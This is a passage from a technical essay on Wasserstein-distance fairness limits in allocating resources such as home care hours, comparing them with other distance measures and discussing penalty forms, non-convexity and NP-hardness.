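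The limit only constrains differences between groups. Speicher, Heidari, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, split the total inequality among individuals into inequality between groups and inequality within them. They show that minimising only inequality between groups can increase both inequality within groups and the total. A decision-maker who also cares about inequality within groups needs another requirement, such as a guaranteed minimum for each person.

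Comparing the chosen groups can also miss a pattern of inequality within them. Suppose four subgroups are the same size, and young men and older women receive 10 hours while young women and older men receive nothing. Men and women then have the same distribution, as do young and older people, but young men and young women are 10 hours apart. Comparing the four subgroups directly would reveal the gap, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as characteristics are added. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 subgroups and 496 pairs.

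### Communities that take turns

Suppose that two communities, A and B, each need 10 units, only 10 are available, and a coin flip decides which community gets all of them. Each community receives 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the distance between their distributions is zero, even though one community gets everything and the other gets nothing in either scenario. The calculation sorts each community's outcomes separately, so it pairs A's outcome on heads with B's outcome on tails and does not use information about what the two receive in the same scenario.

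The literature on rationing separates fairness before chance plays out (ex ante) from fairness afterwards (ex post). *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz, 2021) studies the rationing of medical supplies in a pandemic, when states request help one after another. It measures the fill rate, the share of a state's demand that it receives. The ex-ante criterion is the lowest expected fill rate of any state, and the ex-post criterion is the expected value of the lowest fill rate. If two states have equal demand and there is only enough for one, giving everything to the winner of a coin flip scores 50% on the first criterion and 0% on the second, while an even split scores 50% on both.

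Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, give a similar example with two people who live 2 units apart. If a coin flip places a facility at one of their homes, each person expects to travel 1 unit, the same as if the facility were at the midpoint. But after the coin flip, one of them always travels 2 units. A Wasserstein limit over scenarios would accept both options.

How serious this is depends on the alternatives. When a single good can't be divided, *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization* (2026) argues that flipping a coin is fairer than always giving the good to the same person. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) grants that the flip is fair in expectation but describes the final allocation as highly unfair. If the good can be divided, an even split avoids the problem. Repeating the flip also helps, though slowly.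 After a year of weekly flips, the two communities' totals typically differ by about seven wins, whereas alternation gives them 26 each. Neither repeated flips nor alternation helps when a community can't make up a loss later, as with a shortage of ventilators.

A direct remedy is to limit the average gap between the communities within the same scenario, which is 10 units under the coin flip. This gap is the average distance under the coupling that matches every scenario with itself. W1 is the smallest average distance under any coupling, so it can't exceed the same-scenario gap, and an allocation that keeps that gap below δ also meets the W1 limit.

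Manshadi and colleagues found a simple policy that achieves the best possible guarantee on both ex ante and ex post fairness, so the two need not conflict. When a state's request arrives, the policy divides the remaining supply between that state and later ones, in proportion to the request and the demand expected from later states.

### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a decision should treat similar people similarly. Their rule requires that two people's chances of each result differ by at most d, a measure of how different the two people are for the task at hand. A Wasserstein limit does not require this, because any two members of a group can swap outcomes without changing the group's distribution. A scheme can therefore satisfy the limit while giving one patient 10 hours and a nearly identical patient in the same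 group nothing.

Dwork and colleagues list several ways to exploit this freedom. For example, a firm could invite enough minority candidates to interviews to achieve parity, but deliberately choose weak ones and then cite their poor results to justify later discrimination.

The same problem arises in refugee resettlement, without ill intent. En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, describe two refugees with almost the same profile. An algorithm that maximises employment sends one to a city with many jobs and the other to a remote area, to save the remaining place in the city for a better match who might arrive later. They propose giving both refugees similar chances of each destination and then drawing lots, so the allocation is fair ex ante.

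Individual fairness can limit the distance between groups' outcomes. Suppose it requires any two people's outcomes to differ by at most L times the distance d between them. Let D be the smallest possible average d within pairs when the members of group A are matched with the members of group B. The matched people's outcomes then differ by at most L × D on average, so W1 between the groups' outcomes is at most L × D. D is also a Wasserstein distance, but between the groups' members rather than their outcomes.

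Dwork and colleagues prove this bound for probabilities of a yes-or-no result. They also show that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule that treats similar people similarly produces a gap of exactly this size. Individual fairness therefore keeps outcomes close between similar groups but allows a wide gap between dissimilar ones. For dissimilar groups, fully imposing both individual fairness and parity between groups may leave only trivial solutions, such as giving everybody the same chances. Dwork and colleagues suggest enforcing parity between groups and similar treatment within each group, but relaxing the requirement of similar treatment across groups.

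### Envy-freeness

An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. Each person judges both shares by their own preferences, so nobody has to compare one person's benefit with another's. In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah show how envy-freeness differs from equal benefit. One person values result X at 1 and result Y at 0, and a second person values X at 0 and Y at 1. If both receive Y, neither envies the other, but their benefits are 0 and 1. If each is the only member of a group, W1 is 1, the largest possible value.

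The reverse can also happen. If two people each value their own share at 5 and the other's at 8, the distance is zero but both are envious. Swapping their shares would keep the distance at zero and make both better off.

The Wasserstein limit is closer to equitability, which requires everyone to get the same benefit from their own share. Hossain and colleagues relax equitability by comparing group averages, whereas a Wasserstein limit compares whole distributions. Both comparisons require a common scale for benefits, such as hours of care or unmet demand. People's ratings of their own satisfaction may not be comparable in this way.

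### Matching quotas and robust optimisation

Bleistein and colleagues use optimal transport to assign people to places, with fairness targets that set how much of a group of people goes to a group of places. In their school example, wealthy students tend to live near elite schools, so minimising travel distance produces segregated schools. A city could then require that 60% of poorer students attend elite schools. This target directly constrains the coupling, which is the real assignment of students, whereas the coupling in a Wasserstein limit is only hypothetical.

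A school system can therefore meet one requirement and fail the other. If the outcome is travel distance and both groups have equally short journeys, the segregated system has a Wasserstein distance of zero. A system that meets the 60% target by sending poorer students to elite schools across the city might have a large Wasserstein distance. The two requirements are the same when the outcome is a place at an elite school and the target gives both groups the same admission rate.

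Robust optimisation uses the Wasserstein distance to describe uncertainty about data. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), for example, audits group fairness over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance, or radius, of the observed one. This distance is between the data and what the true population might be. A larger radius makes the audit harder to pass, whereas a larger δ makes the fairness limit easier to meet.

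## Why averages are not enough, and how other distances compare

A limit on the distance between whole distributions is harder to explain and to compute than a limit on the gap between two averages. The argument for it has four steps:

1. People live with their own outcomes, not with their group's average.
2. Groups with equal averages can face very different risks of a very bad outcome.
3. A measure of fairness between groups should therefore depend on the whole distribution of outcomes.
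4. The measure should also rise as outcomes move further apart.

In the home care example, both groups average 5 hours a week, so the mean gap is 0, but W1 is 1.5 hours. Each step is open to a serious objection, and some of the objections are based on cases in which a simpler measure is enough.

### Individual outcomes and group averages

Matching groups' distributions, like matching their averages, doesn't ensure that any individual gets enough. A person with 2 hours of care gains nothing if someone in another group also has 2. If the concern is individual hardship, a guaranteed minimum for everyone addresses it more directly.

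Another objection comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose the outcome is a number that already reflects how good each result is for the person who gets it. Someone choosing between a random place in group A and a random place in group B would then have no reason to prefer either if the averages were equal. On this view, the mistake is to average hours instead of benefits. If the benefit of care grows with the logarithm of hours, a random place in group A is worth as much as a guaranteed 4.4 hours, and a random place in group B as much as a guaranteed 4.9. Comparing average benefits would show that A is worse off, without using any distance between distributions.

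This solution requires agreement on how benefit depends on hours. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, avoid this by considering many utility functions at once. They imagine someone judging a rule before birth, without knowing their characteristics, group or preferences. The rule is fair to within δ if the groups' expected utilities differ by at most δ for every utility function in some family. Different families produce different distances. Functions that change by at most one point per hour give W1, and functions that jump by one point at a single threshold give the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

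W1 accounts for a broader family of preferences than most decision-makers need. The function that gives the full difference of 1.5 between the care groups describes a person for whom 5 hours is ideal and an extra hour is as unwelcome as a missing one. If everybody prefers more care to less, the largest difference is 0.75. A W1 limit therefore protects people with a wide range of preferences, but it can be stricter than their actual preferences require.

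### Equal averages and unequal risks

As with the two communities that had equal expected shortfalls, an average can hide a severe risk when a power cut hits some homes harder than others. He and colleagues cite research on the 2021 Texas power crisis that found the severity and length of outages differed between demographic groups. If every home in one neighbourhood loses power for 2 hours, while 5% of homes in another lose it for 40 hours and the rest never lose it, the difference between the two averages is zero but W1 is 3.8 hours.

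Such cases might be rare in practice. If one group is at least as well off as the other at every rank, W1 equals the mean gap, and a planner could check for this before choosing a measure.

However, a limit on the mean gap can itself produce groups with equal averages and different distributions. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained two neural networks on American survey data about employment, one of them with a penalty on the gap between men's and women's average predictions. The penalty made the averages almost the same, but the distributions still differed. They also give an example in which four of a group's five members score 0.4 and the fifth scores 0.9, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, although most of the first group score lower than anyone in the second.

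These results concern predictions, but an allocation can go wrong in the same way. A council that has to equalise average hours of care at the lowest cost may do so by giving many hours to a few members of the neglected group who live near the depot. The averages would then match, but most of the group would be no better off.

Han and colleagues propose two alternatives to the mean gap. One is the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution functions, which is W1. The other is the area between their density curves, which is twice the total variation distance described below.

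### The case for averages

Averages have practical advantages. Any resident can understand "both groups receive 5 hours on average," and anyone with the group totals and head counts can check it. Computing W1 requires a record for each person, or at least a detailed breakdown.

Averages are also easier to estimate than distances. The average of a random sample does not tend to be too high or too low, but two samples from the same population almost always have some distance between them, even though the true distance is zero. Rychener and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distances that includes W1, the distance between samples is on average at least as large as the true distance between the populations.

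A mean limit is also easier to optimise. If each person's outcome is a linear function of the allocation, a limit of δ on the mean gap requires only two linear constraints:

μ_A − μ_B ≤ δ and μ_B − μ_A ≤ δ

The problem is hard because a Wasserstein limit depends on everyone's rank, which can change with the allocation. Every allocation that meets this limit also meets a mean limit with the same δ, so the mean limit never reduces efficiency more than the Wasserstein limit does. The mean gap is useful for screening even when the final test is a Wasserstein limit, because any allocation whose mean gap exceeds δ will fail that test.

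Equal averages are also sometimes fairer than equal distributions. In an example by Rychener and colleagues, an employer pays candidates according to their predicted skill. The employer can determine younger candidates' skill exactly from their college grades, but older candidates' skill depends on experience that the employer can't observe. In both groups, true skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most accurate method predicts each younger candidate's true skill and gives every older candidate 0.5. The two groups then have the same average prediction, but the W1 distance between their distributions of predictions is 0.25.

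Forcing the two distributions to be identical makes older candidates' pay depend on grades that have nothing to do with their skill. Rychener and colleagues compare this to winning a lottery. If the groups are equal in size, predictions in both now range from 0.25 to 0.75, so those for younger candidates become less accurate too. A limit of δ = 0.25 under W1 would have allowed the original predictions, so the example is mainly an argument against setting δ to zero. A difference in spread also isn't always evidence of neglect. In this example, it arises because the employer knows less about one group.

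### The size of a gap

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference in shares, |F(t) − G(t)|, at any threshold t, while W1 adds up these differences over all thresholds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance therefore stays the same when somebody moves further from the other group, unless the move changes the largest difference.

Suppose that the worst-off member of group A loses their remaining care and goes from 2 hours to 0. The other seven people keep what they had. The largest difference in shares is still 0.25, but it now extends over the thresholds from 0 to 8 hours instead of 2 to 8:

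| Measure | A's worst-off has 2 hours | A's worst-off has 0 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total variation distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite |
| W1 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| W2 | 1.58 hours | 2.35 hours |

The mean gap does rise in this case. But if the best-off member of group A also goes from 8 hours to 10, the mean gap returns to zero, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance stays at 0.25, and W1 rises to 2.5.

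Counting distance is questionable for some outcomes because they have no meaningful scale. A patient who rates a service 4 out of 5 is more satisfied than one who rates it 2, but not necessarily twice as satisfied. Distance may also be irrelevant when only a cut-off matters, such as the income below which a family qualifies for housing. But for hours of care or hours without power, a measure that treats 2 hours and none as equivalent leaves out a difference that matters a great deal to the person affected.

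### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) also describes it in terms of couplings, as the smallest possible share of matched pairs whose outcomes differ. In the care example, the members of A with 4 and 6 hours can be matched to members of B with the same hours, but those with 2 and 8 can't, so the distance is 0.5. Half of A would therefore need different hours to match B's distribution, but the total variation distance doesn't reflect how large those changes would be, which W1 does by averaging them over the whole group.

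The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities p and q that two groups give to each outcome:

KL = Σ p × log(p/q)

If an outcome occurs in the first group but never in the second, then q = 0 and the divergence is infinite. This happens in the care example because nobody in group B receives exactly 2 hours. The divergence is still infinite if the groups are exchanged, because nobody in group A receives exactly 5 hours. In general, exchanging the groups changes the divergence, so a limit on it would have to specify which group comes first or apply in both directions.

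These measures work badly for groups whose outcomes don't overlap. Suppose everyone in one group gets 5 hours and everyone in another gets 5.1. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the divergence is infinite. Both stay the same if the second group gets 10 hours instead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is also 1 in both cases, but W1 rises from 0.1 to 5. If an optimiser were minimising total variation, moving the second group from 10 hours to 6 wouldn't improve its objective, because the outcomes still wouldn't overlap.

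Sorting outcomes into bands creates some overlap. If the bands are 0 to 4 hours, more than 4 to 8 and so on, the groups with 5 and 5.1 hours become identical. But a boundary at 5.05 would make them completely different, so the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function k(x, y), called a kernel, that scores how similar two outcomes are. It compares the similarity within groups with the similarity between them:

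MMD² = (average k within A) + (average k within B) − 2 × (average k between A and B)

Whether MMD reflects the size of a gap depends on the kernel. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, is 1 for identical outcomes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A parameter called the bandwidth sets how quickly it falls. With a bandwidth of 1 hour, gaps of 4 and 40 hours produce almost the same MMD. Other kernels avoid this. Rychener and colleagues describe one for which MMD² is the area under the squared difference (F − G)². In the care example, this area rises from 0.375 to 0.5 when the worst-off person loses their care.

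Squaring makes harm to a small share of people count for less. If a share s of one group is g hours behind and everyone else is level with the other group, W1 is s × g, but MMD² with this kernel is s² × g. For a 10-hour gap affecting 1% of the group, W1 is 0.1 and MMD² is 0.001. This is a serious drawback if the purpose is to protect a few people from severe shortfalls.

The main advantage of MMD is computational. Programmers usually train large prediction models by adjusting them using one small random batch of data at a time, which works well only if the adjustments go in the right direction on average. Rychener and colleagues show how to achieve this for squared MMD. In their experiments, their method gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than existing methods, and was sometimes orders of magnitude faster. This advantage matters less for an allocation among a few hundred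 known people, because a computer can handle all their outcomes at once.

### Inequalities between the distances

Let KS be the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and R the difference between the highest and lowest outcomes in the two groups combined. The height |F − G| is never more than KS, and it is zero outside this range, so the area W1 is at most R × KS. Let w be the total length of the thresholds at which |F − G| equals KS. The area above those thresholds alone is w × KS. Therefore:

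w × KS ≤ W1 ≤ R × KS

In the care example, |F − G| is 0.25 from 2 to 8 hours, so w and R are both 6 and W1 is exactly 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 hours.

KS and W1 are similar only when w and R are of similar size, although Ye and colleagues conclude from bounds of this kind that the two measures are rather similar. If outcomes can range from 0 to 168 hours a week, R is 168, so a KS of 0.05 guarantees only that W1 is at most 8.4 hours. KS can also be large when W1 is small, because w can be tiny. For the groups with 5 and 5.1 hours of care, w and W1 are both 0.1 hours, while KS is 1.

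If all outcomes are multiples of some unit s, then w is at least s. Gibbs and Su give a stronger result for this case, which also covers total variation (TV):

KS ≤ TV ≤ W1/s

When care is allocated in whole hours, a W1 of 0.1 hours guarantees that KS is at most 0.1. If it is allocated in whole minutes instead, s is 1/60 of an hour, and the bound is useful only if W1 is below one minute.

Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, consider a distribution with a bounded density, meaning that no narrow range of outcomes contains too many people. Suppose the density of G is never above C, and F exceeds G by KS at some threshold. Moving up from there, F can't fall and G rises by at most C per hour, so the area between them contains a triangle of height KS and base KS/C. If G is the larger function, the same argument works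 moving down. The triangle's area can't exceed W1, which gives:

KS ≤ √(2C × W1)

If one group's hours are spread evenly from 0 to 10, C is 0.1. A W1 of 0.1 hours then limits KS to about 0.14, but at a W1 of 5 hours or more the bound gives no information, because KS never exceeds 1.

For higher orders, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives an inequality between orders that, combined with W1 ≤ R × KS, leads to:

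Wq ≤ R × KS^(1/q)

If outcomes span a range of 10 hours and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between two groups is 0.01, W1 can be at most 0.1 hours, but W2 can be as high as 1 hour. A small KS distance therefore limits W2 much less tightly than it limits W1.

### Units and outliers

Gibbs and Su note that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance stays the same under any rescaling that keeps outcomes in the same order. The Wasserstein distance depends on the scale, so rescaling can reverse which of two plans has the smaller distance. Suppose that everyone in A receives 2 hours and everyone in B receives 4 under one plan, and that everyone in A receives 10 and everyone in B receives 13 under another. The first plan has the smaller Wasserstein distance in hours (2 against 3), but the second has the smaller distance when hours are converted to natural logarithms (0.26 against 0.69). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov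 distance is 1 under both plans on either scale.

Both scales involve a value judgement. Using hours assumes that the step from 0 to 2 matters as much as the step from 6 to 8, while using logarithms makes any difference between no care and some care infinitely large. A decision-maker should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results, because otherwise they could easily pick the one that favours their preferred plan.

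The distances also differ in how they respond to extreme outcomes. Gibbs and Su repeat an example in which everyone in one group has an outcome of 0, while in the other group a share 1/n has an outcome of n and the rest have 0. As n grows, W1 stays at 1, W2 equals √n and grows without limit, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance equals 1/n and shrinks towards zero.

Data errors also distort higher-order distances much more than W1. Suppose two groups of 100 people have identical outcomes, the highest of which is 8 hours, and a clerk enters one 8 as 80. W1 becomes 0.72 hours, W2 becomes 7.2 and W∞ becomes 72. The mean gap also becomes 0.72, so W1 is no more sensitive to this error than the mean gap is.

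Removing outliers automatically would be a mistake, since the person with an extreme outcome may be the one the limit should protect. Checking the most extreme records individually is safer. Capping outcomes also helps if more of the good makes no difference above a certain level.

### Limits at chosen quantiles or thresholds

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) argues that matching whole distributions is often too restrictive. It proposes requiring only that the same share of each group fall at or below each of a few chosen thresholds. In the strictest version, the decision-maker sets both the thresholds and the shares. For example, a quarter of each group might have to score 30 or less, and half 50 or less. If the groups' cumulative distributions are continuous and strictly increasing, this fixes each group's lower quartile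 at 30 and its median at 50.

These requirements resemble those governments already use. British rules on the gender pay gap and the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive call for medians and quartiles. Audits of American lenders usually compare approval rates at the lenders' own cut-offs. If a score of 600 is enough to get a loan, the share of each group scoring at least 600 matters more than a gap between 750 and 780.

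Charpentier and colleagues also criticise methods based on optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, because the results depend on the chosen cost of moving outcomes and can be sensitive to outliers. Rescaling outcomes without changing their order does not affect whether groups are equal at a quantile. Nor does it affect whether they meet a tolerance expressed as a share of people, provided that the threshold is rescaled too. But a tolerance in the outcome's own unit, such as a rule that medians may differ by at most 1 hour, depends on that unit just as a Wasserstein limit does.

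In tests on simulated data and on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, Charpentier and colleagues reduced the gaps near the chosen thresholds and usually lost less accuracy than they would have by matching whole distributions. But they warn that badly chosen points can hide disparities elsewhere, and that an organisation could use the method to comply only superficially. They recommend reporting the chosen points, testing alternatives and checking other measures.

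In the care example, if the only threshold is 3 hours, one member of A and nobody in B falls below it. That count is the same whether the person receives 2 hours or none. A council could also satisfy the rule by raising that person to just over 3 hours, even if group A remained behind at every other threshold.

More thresholds reduce this problem and bring the method closer to W1. When all outcomes are whole hours, W1 in hours is the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares at every whole-hour threshold. A W1 limit therefore limits only the total, so the difference at one threshold can be larger if the differences at others are smaller. Separate limits don't allow this, so they are better when one threshold matters more than the rest.

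### Choosing a measure

The mean gap is the best choice when the outcome measures benefit on a scale everyone accepts, when only group totals are available, or when one group is behind at every rank. Otherwise, it is mainly useful as a quick first test.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is more suitable than the Wasserstein distance for outcomes that have an order but no meaningful unit, such as satisfaction ratings. It also suits scores whose cut-off will be chosen later, because a limit on this distance also limits the difference between groups' selection rates at every possible cut-off. If the cut-offs are already fixed, limiting the difference only at those points is simpler and less restrictive.

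Total variation suits categories with no order, such as which of several equally good schools a child attends. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite, which makes it a poor fairness limit for small groups with numerical outcomes. MMD is most useful for training a prediction model on a very large dataset, although the user should check how the kernel treats rare, severe gaps.

W1 is the strongest candidate when the outcome has a meaningful unit and the size of a shortfall matters at every level, as with hours of care or unmet demand. W2 is preferable when large gaps deserve extra weight and the extreme records are reliable. If people suffer serious harm below some level, either distance should be combined with a separate limit on the share of each group below that level, because a few people can still be there even when the average gap is small.

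## Adding the fairness limit to an allocation problem

A decision-maker who has settled on a distance still has to weigh it against efficiency. Let V(x) be the efficiency of an allocation x, V* the highest efficiency that any feasible allocation reaches, and W(x) the largest Wasserstein distance between any two groups under x. Researchers combine these in three ways:

Limit form: maximise V(x) subject to W(x) ≤ δ

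Penalty form: maximise V(x) − λ × W(x)

Allowance form: minimise W(x) subject to V(x) ≥ (1 − ε) × V*

The limit form requires a value for δ in the outcome's own unit, such as 1 hour of care a week. It suits a regulator who can say how large a gap is tolerable. However, there may be no feasible allocation that meets the limit, for example because existing contracts guarantee one group far more than the others can get.

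The allowance form always has a solution, because the most efficient allocation is within the allowance. But the decision-maker must first solve the problem without fairness to find V*, and the smallest distance within the allowance may still be large. Ye and colleagues use this form for costs, with a cap of V* + ε|V*|. The absolute value matters when V* is negative, meaning that the lowest cost is a profit. If V* is −£100 and ε is 5%, the cap is −£95, so the profit can fall by £5. He and colleagues set the cap directly as an amount of money.

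In the penalty form, λ is the rate at which the decision-maker would trade efficiency for a smaller distance. If efficiency is in pounds and the distance is in hours, a λ of 500 means that they would give up £500 to bring the groups one hour closer. Few people could name such a figure in advance, and they couldn't tell from λ what distance would result. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example from machine learning in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a penalty that achieved this without overshooting took seven full training runs. The paper also argues that penalties weaken accountability. Anyone can check whether an allocation meets a published δ, and raising δ is a visible change of policy, but lowering λ can look like technical tuning. The paper accepts penalties for goals that are preferences rather than requirements.

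### Points that a penalty can miss

The trade-off curve shows the highest efficiency available for each limit on the distance. The limit form and the allowance form trace the same curve. For example, if V* is 100 and the most efficient plan with a distance of at most 2 hours has an efficiency of 86, the decision-maker can reach that plan with δ = 2 or ε = 14%. The only complication is that when allocations tie on efficiency, a solver might return one with a larger distance than necessary.

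When the problem is convex, every point on the curve is optimal in the penalty form for some λ. The curve then never bends upwards, so at every point some straight line touches it from above, and the slope of that line is the λ that makes the point optimal. Where the curve is straight, all the points on that stretch are optimal for the same λ, so choosing λ doesn't determine which one you get.

Without convexity, some points may be optimal for no λ at all. Suppose that a council has only three plans:

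| Plan | Efficiency | Distance (hours) | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 88 | 80 | 72 |
| 2 | 86 | 2 | 80 | 76 | 72 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Plan 1 scores highest when λ is below 5, and plan 3 does when it is above 5. Plan 2 never scores highest because its efficiency is below 90, the value at 2 hours on the straight line between the other two plans. Yet plan 2 is the right choice for a council that can tolerate a distance of 2 hours but not 4. The same can happen with a continuous range of options. Ramirez and colleagues describe a problem with one continuous variable in which every penalty gives a solution at one end of the range or the other, even though the constrained solution lies strictly between them.

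Replacing the distance with its square changes which plans a penalty can select. The squared distances of the three plans are 16, 4 and 0, and at λ = 1.3 their scores are 79.2, 80.8 and 80, so plan 2 now has the highest score. Squaring doesn't change the result under a limit, since W(x) ≤ 2 and W(x)² ≤ 4 allow the same plans.

### Penalties in machine learning

Researchers who train prediction models often use the penalty form anyway, because gradient descent, the standard training method, is easiest to apply to a single objective. Rychener and colleagues note that hard fairness limits often make training nonconvex and unsuitable for gradient descent, so researchers usually relax them.

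*Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization* (2019) proposed a penalty on the W2 distance between two groups' scores. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) penalised the W1 distance from each group's scores to their barycentre, a common distribution as close as possible to all the groups. Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues extended such penalties to numerical predictions and to more than two groups in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (2020).

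Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, solve a penalised problem exactly for two groups, which makes the effect of λ easy to see. Their objective adds λ times a measure of unfairness to the average squared change in predictions. When the measure is the square of W2 and the model knows each person's group, the solution shrinks every gap between people of the same rank to the same fraction of its original size:

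remaining fraction = p_A p_B / (p_A p_B + λ)

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. With λ = 0.25, half of each gap remains if the groups are equal in size, but only about 26% remains if one group makes up 90% of the population. The penalty has more effect when one group is small because changing that group's predictions adds little to the population's average error. The same λ therefore leads to different levels of fairness in different towns, while δ sets a maximum distance that doesn't depend on the groups' sizes.

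The choice of distance also affects the solution. A total variation penalty either closes the gap between two matched people completely or leaves both predictions unchanged. For equal groups and λ = 1, it closes matched gaps of up to 2 units and leaves larger ones as they are. Generali Lince and colleagues describe this as parity for a subset of individuals, and the squared W2 penalty as a compromise across the population. The total variation penalty would be a strange choice for hours of care, since it doesn't reduce the widest gaps.

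Training can also use real constraints. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that three constrained methods brought the predictions for white and non-white people closer together than training that ignored fairness did.

### Why the limit is usually not convex

Suppose group B has two members with fixed outcomes of 0 and 1, and the decision-maker sets the outcomes of group A's two members. The allocations (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give group A the same distribution as group B, so the W1 distance between the groups is zero. At the midpoint of these allocations, (0.5, 0.5), W1 is 0.5 because each member of A is half a unit away from the member of B at the same rank. The average of two allocations that satisfy the fairness limit can therefore violate it.

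The Wasserstein distance is not convex in the outcomes because people's ranks change with the allocation. At (0, 1), the first member of A has the lower outcome in A and is matched with the member of B whose outcome is 0. At (1, 0), the same person has the higher outcome and is matched with the member of B whose outcome is 1. For a fixed matching, the average gap is a convex function of the outcomes. At each allocation, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest of these average gaps, and the minimum of several convex functions is usually not convex.

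If the outcomes x and y of A's two members can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, W1 is (1 − |x − y|)/2. A limit of δ = 0.2 then requires x and y to differ by at least 0.6, so the allowed allocations form two separate regions, depending on which member has the higher outcome. Suppose efficiency is 2x + y. The best allocation is (1, 0.4) in the region where x is higher, with an efficiency of 2.4, and (0.4, 1) in the other, with an efficiency of 1.8. A solver that starts in the second region and makes small improvements will stop at 1.8, because every path to the better region breaks the limit. With two groups of 20, there can be as many regions as there are one-to-one matchings between the groups, which is more than 10¹⁸, although many of the regions may overlap.

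Averaging allocations narrows the spread of outcomes, but a limit on the Wasserstein distance sometimes requires one group's outcomes to be at least as spread out as another's. The average of two allocations that meet the limit can therefore violate it. A limit on the mean gap doesn't have this problem. In the example, the mean gap is zero at both allocations and at their midpoint.

### The hardness theorem

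Minimising the largest distance is NP-hard even when amounts are divisible, outcomes are linear and any loss of efficiency is allowed. Ye and colleagues prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard in this case, meaning that it stays NP-hard even when all its numbers are small.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. A planner must choose a plan that works in at least m − k of m possible scenarios, and may decide which k scenarios to give up. The proof turns this into a fairness problem as follows:

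1. Group A has one member for each scenario, with an outcome between 0 and 1. If the outcome is 1, the plan must work in that scenario. If it is 0, the plan may fail there.
2. Group B also has m members, of whom k have a fixed outcome of 0 and the rest have a fixed outcome of 1.
3. The distance between the groups is zero only if exactly k of A's outcomes are 0 and all the others are 1.

A method that finds the smallest distance would therefore also show whether a suitable plan exists. Matching B's distribution forces each of A's outcomes to be 0 or 1, although they could otherwise take any value in between. With 100 scenarios and 5 allowed failures, there are about 75 million ways to choose which scenarios may fail.

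The limit form is also hard, because deciding whether any allocation meets δ = 0 is the same problem. The penalty form is hard too, because it reduces to minimising the distance when all allocations are equally efficient.

Ye and colleagues show that minimising the Gelbrich bound, which uses only each group's mean and standard deviation, is also strongly NP-hard, even for two groups. An upper limit on a group's standard deviation is a convex constraint when outcomes are linear in the allocation, but matching another group's standard deviation can also require a lower limit, which is not convex.

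### When the order within each group is fixed

The problem becomes convex if the decision-maker knows in advance who will rank where in each group, and efficiency and the other constraints are themselves convex. For two groups of n people with sorted outcomes aᵢ and bᵢ, a W1 limit needs only one extra variable tᵢ for the gap at each rank:

tᵢ ≥ aᵢ − bᵢ, tᵢ ≥ bᵢ − aᵢ, and (1/n) Σ tᵢ ≤ δ

All of these constraints are linear. A W2 limit replaces the last constraint with (1/n) Σ tᵢ² ≤ δ², which is still convex. A W∞ limit requires every tᵢ to be at most δ. In the home care example, moving one hour a week from the best-off member of group A to the worst-off gives A's members 3, 4, 6 and 7 hours. The members stay in the same order, the gap is now 1 hour at every rank, and W1 falls from 1.5 to 1.

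Income support can fit this case. If the outcome is household income after benefits, and a household loses less than £1 of benefit for each extra £1 it earns, then no household overtakes one that earns more. Small adjustments to hours of care also fit if people next to each other in the ranking start at least an hour apart and the council can change each person's hours by at most half an hour, because nobody can then overtake anyone else. Otherwise, the decision-maker can impose an order, for example by requiring that people with greater assessed needs never get fewer hours.

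Imposing an order that isn't required may reduce efficiency. In the two-person example, requiring the second member of A to stay ahead removes the region with an efficiency of 2.4 and leaves only the one with 1.8. But an allocation that meets the fairness limit under a fixed matching always meets the true limit too, because any matching's average gap is at least as large as W1.

There are other convex cases. If everyone in one group has the same fixed outcome c, W1 is the average distance of the other group's outcomes from c, whatever their order. If one group is worse off at every rank in every feasible allocation, W1 equals the gap between the groups' means, which is easy to limit.

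### Choosing the quantile functions directly

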